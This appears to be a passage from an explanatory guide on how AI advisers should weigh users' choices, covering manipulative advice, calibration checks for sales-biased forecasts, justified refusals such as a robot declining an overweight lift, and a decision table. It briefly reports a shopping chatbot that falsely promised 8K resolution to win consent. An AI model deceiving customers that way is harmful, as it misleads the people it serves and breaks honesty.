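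A system can also use advice to get the user to agree to what it already planned to do. The shopping chatbot that falsely promised 8K resolution always had the customer's consent. True statements can steer people too. In Pettigrew's adoption example, mentioning only the 70% of parents who are glad would encourage someone to apply, while mentioning only the negative average would discourage her. An honest adviser would describe all three groups and let her decide how much the risk matters.

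A designer can check whether a system's advice is honest by comparing its forecasts with people's later judgements. If the system tells people they have an 80% chance of loving durian, about 80% of those who try it should later say they love it. The designer should also check the forecasts for people who tried durian against the system's advice. If forecasts are consistently too high for whichever option earns the company more, the advice is biased towards sales.

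Sometimes an assistant shouldn't do what it is told, because the person can't understand the choice or because other people would bear the risk. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. An assistant that refuses can still offer another way to reach the person's goal. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate that exceeds the robot's rated limit. The robot can comply, refuse and express worry that someone will get hurt, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly, which would serve the supervisor's purpose without the danger. Participants rate each response for appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy and other qualities.

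### Choosing between them

The table below is for adults who understand the choice they are making, when it mainly affects themselves. "Who knows more" means who knows more about what the option will be worth to the person choosing, after both sides have had a chance to look up the facts.

| Example | Can she undo it? | Who knows more? | Will it change her values? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
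| A familiar fruit | Yes | She does | No | Follow her choice and learn from it |
| A film that viewers like her love | Yes | The system | No | Tell her why she might like it, then follow her choice |
| A first durian | Yes | Neither | No | Offer a trial if enough meals remain, and accept a refusal |
| Piano lessons or a betting app | At first | Either | Yes | Explain how it may change what she wants, leave the first step to her, and keep to any limits she has set |
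| Selling a family heirloom | No | She does | No | Ask her to confirm, then follow her choice |
| An operation with well-known results | No | The system | No | Explain the evidence, check that she has understood it, then follow her choice |
| An untested treatment | No | Neither | No | Tell her that nobody knows, look for a partial trial or a safe delay, then follow her choice |
| A first child | No | Neither | Yes | Describe what a range of parents report, including those with regrets, don't use her predicted later approval as an argument, and follow her choice |
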